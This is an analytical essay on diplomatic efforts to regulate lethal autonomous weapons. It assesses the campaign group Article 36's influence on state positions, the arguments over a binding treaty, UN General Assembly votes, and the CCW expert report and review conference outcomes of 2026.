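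The phrase "ethically unacceptable" is similarly open to interpretation, since each government can decide for itself whether it covers targeting people. At an international Red Cross conference later in 2024, states and national Red Cross societies could sign a pledge, RCRC Conference's *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, that built on the Vienna conference. The pledge covers a ban on systems that people cannot use lawfully and with meaningful human control, but it does not mention a ban on ethical grounds.

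Human Rights Watch's *Resounding Support for a ‘Killer Robots’ Treaty* (2024) reported that most supporters of a treaty want to ban systems that target people. If so, the hosts may have left the ban out to keep the support of as many governments as possible. Alternatively, campaigners may want the ban more than the governments on their side do.

Article 36 favoured the UN General Assembly as the forum, where no single country has a veto. Klare found that most participants in Vienna appeared to agree, but several governments still preferred the CCW, and Austria did not name a forum in the summary.

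### How much influence did Article 36 have?

Article 36 clearly influenced the vocabulary, since governments used its phrase "meaningful human control" in their joint statements. But the phrase had been in general use for years, so its appearance in the Belén and Freetown texts does not show that Article 36 contributed to either.

The two-tier structure is weaker evidence of Article 36's influence than it looks, because it could also have come from the ICRC. Moyes's 2019 sketch was early enough for others to have borrowed from it, but in 2021 the ICRC recommended that states ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restrict the rest. The ICRC also had at least as good an opportunity to be heard. Its president, Spoljaric Egger (2023), in *ICRC president statement to the Regional Conference*, warned the Belén delegates about losing control over the use of force.

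In 2021 the African Group, which speaks for African states in the Geneva talks, called for a legally binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations to ensure meaningful human control. The ECOWAS delegates cited this statement in Freetown, so they could have written the same commitment even if Moyes had not attended.

Costa Rica and Sierra Leone had also belonged to a group of 13 that proposed a draft CCW protocol on autonomous weapons in July 2022. When the group revised the draft in 2023, it added a separate section on regulations and took parts of that section from a paper by a US-led group of states, so the group was not closely following Article 36's programme.

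According to Kmentt (2026), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Mini-Symposium*, the hosts Austria, Costa Rica and Sierra Leone also worked together in the group of 11 countries that put forward the first General Assembly resolution on these weapons in 2023. One would therefore expect some similarity between their conference texts, with or without Article 36.

The best evidence for Article 36's influence is the detail of Austria's May 2024 submission to the UN. In Austria's view, meaningful human control depends on a functional understanding of the weapon, an adequate assessment of the context, and limits on duration, area, number of engagements and types of target. Article 36 lists its three duties in the same order. Austria also treats the limits as following from the understanding and the assessment, and Moyes reasons about target profiles in the same way.

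This match is more significant because Moyes had argued for these duties in front of Austrian officials when one of them was still in doubt. In *International law and safeguarding human control*, presented at an online conference that Austria organised in September 2021, Moyes (2021) set out both prohibitions and the positive obligations. Moyes thought there was general recognition of the need to limit area and duration, but less agreement on an obligation to understand the technology, which Austria put first in 2024.

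In the same talk, Moyes made a less familiar argument based on European data protection law, which gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions made purely by automated processing. He took this as a sign that governments already saw the need for a legal response to such decisions. In its 2024 chair's summary, Austria similarly pointed to civilian laws on automated decisions that harm people without a human explanation. Other speakers may have raised this too, but it is a more distinctive overlap than a general preference for two tiers.

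Still, much of Austria's submission came from other sources. The ICRC also wants limits on types of target, which Article 36's 2024 list does not include. Austria's proposed ban on systems whose effects people cannot adequately explain, predict or control closely resembles the ICRC's. Austria names the ICRC in the submission but does not mention Article 36. Article 36 may also have taken some wording from Austria, which wrote of a "functional understanding" three months before Article 36 used the phrase in its comments on the Geneva draft.

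Andreas Bilgeri, the Austrian diplomat who co-moderated Moyes's panel, discussed the conference in Ethik und Militär's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024). He credited civil society with a "crucial and active role", including in mobilising states, but did not name Article 36. Diplomats seldom have much reason to name the campaigners whose ideas they use, so the omission is weak evidence for or against the group's influence.

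Article 36 may have influenced Austria, but it did not persuade Austria to support its proposed ban on all systems that target people. Austria would ban systems that engage people "in a manner that violates the dignity and worth of the human person" and offends against the principles of humanity or the public conscience. A government that did not think every system that targets people violates their dignity could accept Austria's rule and still put an automatic sentry gun in a fenced military zone.

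Moyes had conceded in 2021 that existing law does not directly require a complete ban, which he defended on moral and precautionary grounds. The ban is therefore probably harder to win support for than the rules on control, which Article 36 can present as a way of applying law that governments already accept.

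## The case against a new treaty, and what states have decided since

In March 2023 Breaking Defense, an American news site, asked the US State Department about the Belén communiqué. The department replied that it was still "not the right time to begin negotiating a legally binding instrument". Governments in the Geneva expert group disagreed about which weapons they were discussing and what problem they were trying to solve, and the department thought it irresponsible to start "a negotiation that is likely to fail".

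It wanted the group to clarify how the law of war applies to these weapons, using a proposal the United States had made with several allies. It argued that governments that wanted a treaty should support this too, because a responsible treaty would need the same groundwork, and that armed forces could start applying the proposal at once.

### Why some governments oppose a treaty

The State Department also had an alternative to a treaty. On 16 February 2023, a week before the Belén conference, the United States published a political declaration on the military use of AI and autonomy. It sets out non-binding guidelines for designing, developing and using such systems, including review by senior officials and safeguards against unintended behaviour. Klare writes that Britain and several other US allies also favoured voluntary limits.

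Governments can adopt voluntary standards without years of negotiation and ratification. The declaration also covers military AI in general, including software that only suggests targets, which a treaty on autonomous weapons would leave out. But governments can drop voluntary standards just as easily. The department itself said that states had to back their commitments with action, and contrasted its own published policies with the "opaque" ones of Russia and China.

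In September 2026, at a meeting to prepare for that year's CCW review conference, Russia's delegate said that the law of war already applied fully to weapons using AI. Russia saw no convincing arguments for further restrictions, and thought these weapons had big advantages that could reduce harm. It also held that each state should decide for itself how to exercise human control. The United Nations' record of the meeting, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, is an automatic transcript, partly of interpreters, so its exact wording is less reliable than the positions it reports.

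Singapore's argument at the same meeting was perhaps the strongest, because Singapore itself hopes for binding rules eventually. Its delegate said that a treaty would "hardly be considered effective" if the states most able to develop and use these weapons did not join it. India added that states face different security conditions, and that rules should not stigmatise a technology or impede legitimate research.

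### Is existing law enough?

A weapon that nobody can direct at a military target is already illegal, whatever technology it uses. Commanders must also distinguish civilians from combatants and take precautions to spare civilians. A treaty that only repeated these rules would add little, and supporters of a treaty that went further would have to show what the existing rules lack.

Article 36 has challenged governments that rely on existing law to say how it applies to specific cases. One test is Article 36's example of a weapon that homes in on engine heat. If a commander leaves one searching a road for six hours, the law requires precautions, but it does not specify whether six hours is too long, or whether judging the road once, at the start, is enough to verify that a lorry arriving near the end is a lawful target. The ICRC and Sari disagree about when a user can carry out that verification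 at all.

The United States has partly conceded the point. In September 2026 its delegate said that the expert group had needed more time to agree on how existing rules apply to the use of these weapons, and on when a modified system needs a new legal review. After more than ten years of talks, it is hard to argue that the law already gives clear answers. The United States wants to clarify the law instead of adding to it, which is consistent with what the State Department wrote in 2023.

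However, when governments clarify the law in a non-binding text, each can keep its own reading. Turkey stated its reading on 4 September 2026, shortly before the group adopted its final report. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate denied that "control and human judgment" set any new legal standard and said that the word "must" in the text only reflects obligations each state already has. Turkey is not a party to Additional Protocol I, which contains the duty to review new weapons, and neither are the United States, India and Israel.

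Existing law therefore probably cannot give all users the same standard, though a treaty would do so only for the states that joined it. The proposed ban on targeting people is a separate matter. Governments that want this ban need new law, as Moyes accepts, while those that reject it can consistently say they do not need new law.

### The CCW or the General Assembly

Klare reported that Australia, Canada, Italy, Japan, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States said at Vienna that the CCW remained the most appropriate forum. Their main argument is about who takes part. In September 2026 Japan pointed out that the CCW has 128 parties, "including major players". The United Kingdom called it "uniquely suited" to the work, and South Korea warned that splitting the effort between forums would weaken it.

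Some governments that want a treaty also prefer to keep the talks in the CCW, so that preference is not always a delaying tactic. At the September meeting, South Africa asked for a negotiating mandate but cautioned against moving the talks elsewhere, because it wanted states with different security interests and technology in the same talks.

Supporters of negotiating in the General Assembly answer that the powers take part in the CCW because they can block it. At Vienna, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns on risks from AI, called the CCW process "a dead end" for this reason. In the General Assembly a majority could start negotiations, but nobody could make the minority join the resulting treaty. Negotiations for the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons began there, and no nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty.

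Minor addressed this problem in *Code and Conflict*, a May 2025 paper for the Friedrich Ebert Foundation, a German political foundation. According to Article 36's summary of the paper in *New analysis* (2025), Minor thinks legal rules would reduce risks and protect civilians "even if not all states join". A broad range of countries could already negotiate such rules, and Minor wanted states with military interests in these weapons to take part and to weigh the benefits of regulation against the benefits of having none.

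For this to work, a treaty has to influence governments that reject it. Its members could refuse to buy prohibited systems or use them in joint operations, which would make the systems less attractive to build. A government might also avoid a weapon that most others condemn.

The 1997 mine treaty gives mixed evidence. The United States never joined it but hardly used anti-personnel mines in the decades that followed. The treaty may not be the only reason, since the United States had already stopped exporting them in 1992. Russia, also outside the treaty, has laid mines on a huge scale in Ukraine. In 2024 the United States agreed to send Ukraine anti-personnel mines, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states began leaving the treaty because they feared a Russian attack.

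This suggests that such a norm can restrain states outside the treaty if they care about their reputation and have other weapons available, but it weakens when a government fears losing a war. A norm on autonomous weapons would also be harder to police, because observers can recognise a mine but can't see a drone's settings.

But Minor's modest claim does not depend on restraining Russia. A treaty would at least bind its members, and its supporters at Vienna included Germany, Brazil and Pakistan, which all have substantial armed forces. Singapore's objection is strong against a treaty meant to prevent an arms race among the great powers, but much weaker against one meant to set a standard for other states.

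### The General Assembly votes

In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the ICRC jointly called on states to conclude a treaty by 2026. The General Assembly then took up the subject but left the negotiations in Geneva.

| Date | For | Against | Abstained | What the resolution did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | Asked the Secretary-General to report on states' views |
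| December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Set up informal consultations in New York, held in May 2025 |
| October 2026 (committee vote) | 163 | 5 | 9 | Called on the CCW to begin negotiations |

Russia opposed all three resolutions. The United States did not vote against either of the first two, but in October 2026 it joined Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea in opposing the third.

The 163 votes for the resolution can't all be counted as support for a treaty, because it asked for negotiations on "an instrument" and did not specify a binding one, as Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. A few weeks later, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, which is still about half the members of the United Nations.

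### The expert report of September 2026

In 2023 the members of the CCW asked the expert group to agree on "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), a page by Automated Decision Research, the research team of Stop Killer Robots. The group did so by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. It also agreed on a description of a lethal autonomous weapon system, which weakened one of the State Department's objections from 2023.

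The description covers a combination of weapons and other components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by its operator and "in a way that results in loss of life". The previous December, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) still had the phrase "functionally integrated combination". The new wording makes it harder to escape the rules by splitting a system up. Article 36 had worried that the similar phrase "integrated combination" could allow this, but there is no sign that the experts changed the wording because of Article 36.

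Sari welcomes the agreement as a breakthrough but doubts it settles much. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), he argues that in a network of sensors and computers, almost any component that could contribute to a strike might now count as part of a weapon. Governments might then have to review equipment that is not itself a weapon. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said the new words meant the same as the old ones.

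The chair also stated for the record that the description depends on what a system can do, not on what its designers intended. An anti-missile gun that could shoot down an airliner would therefore seem to fall within it. If the people planning an attack pick out a particular formation, that counts as a specific group of targets, but if they give the system a class of objects to choose from, the system falls within the description. Moyes makes much the same distinction.

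Stop Killer Robots (2025), in a speech by Minor, had urged the group to keep a broad scope with both prohibitions and positive obligations. The group kept the scope fairly broad, though limited to lethal systems, but governments disagree about whether it kept the two tiers. France and Spain said it had, Cuba said it had not, and Brazil said it had diluted the prohibitions.

The report seems to keep a two-tier outline but add little to the upper tier. The ICRC saw a structure of prohibitions and restrictions in it, but complained that the group had mostly restated general rules of existing law. Brazil noted that the final version did not even recognise the existing prohibition on weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate or limit, a rule close to the ban on uncontrollable systems that Article 36 wants.

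The report does not include a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC listed such a ban among the outstanding issues. Stop Killer Robots (2026) had complained in August that the draft did not address these weapons.

Article 36's positive obligations fared somewhat better. The experts included measures to support control and human judgement, and a requirement that people can understand how a system's use and effects will vary with circumstances. But they dropped a requirement for new legal reviews after modifications, and references to reliability, predictability and traceability. Norway also regretted that no rule required a person to authorise important changes to a system's targets or mission. Moyes had worried about such changes in 2019.

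Austria said a few delegations had forced many of the cuts at the last minute and the outcome was "quite below our expectations", but it still wanted to negotiate on that basis. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the text a sufficient foundation for negotiations. The number of states prepared to use the group's work as a basis for negotiations had grown from 42 in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later.

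### The review conference of November 2026

Much of the effort to turn this support into a mandate came from states in the regions that had met in Belén and Freetown. At the final session of the expert group, Brazil spoke for 47 states in favour of negotiations, and Algeria did the same for the African parties to the CCW. In October, Brazil, Mexico and Panama joined Austria, Belgium, Ireland and New Zealand in proposing 25 days of talks in 2027 to draft a protocol (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*).

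Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, chaired the committee responsible for the subject. On 23 October he proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028, leading to a draft protocol. His plan gave governments a year longer than the group of seven wanted, perhaps to make it easier for reluctant states to accept.

The conference opened on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). A clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. But the CCW decides by consensus, so Schialer also needed Russia and the United States to agree.

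Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text changed. By Thursday evening, delegates had put its main provisions in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. On Friday the proposal became a "framework protocol", then a plain protocol, and then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two on Saturday morning, the proposal was to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, delegates had replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and removed the reference to prohibitions and restrictions.

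In their final decision, states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years. They left the question of its legal force to a later meeting, where any state can object again. The deadline that Guterres and the ICRC had set will therefore pass without a treaty.

Løvold considers this a failure and thinks states serious about binding rules will now have to pursue them outside the CCW. He openly favours a treaty, and his description of the outcome as non-committal is slightly harsh, because the experts now have to draft an instrument, whereas under the previous mandate they could only list elements of one. The New Indian Express reports that the conference president, Julien Thöni, told AFP the work should establish which weapons the law of war forbids and which ones states can regulate. That allows for two tiers, but as Thöni described it, the upper tier would contain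 only weapons that are already illegal.

Stop Killer Robots called the result a "watered-down mandate" with no clear path to a binding instrument. That seems fair. The argument for staying in the CCW was that the main military powers would accept rules there, but so far they have agreed only to a description of the weapons and to further drafting.

The choice of forum also leaves out some governments that had called for a treaty. Caribbean and West African states that remain outside the CCW can vote on autonomous weapons in the General Assembly but will have no say in whether the CCW adopts the draft.
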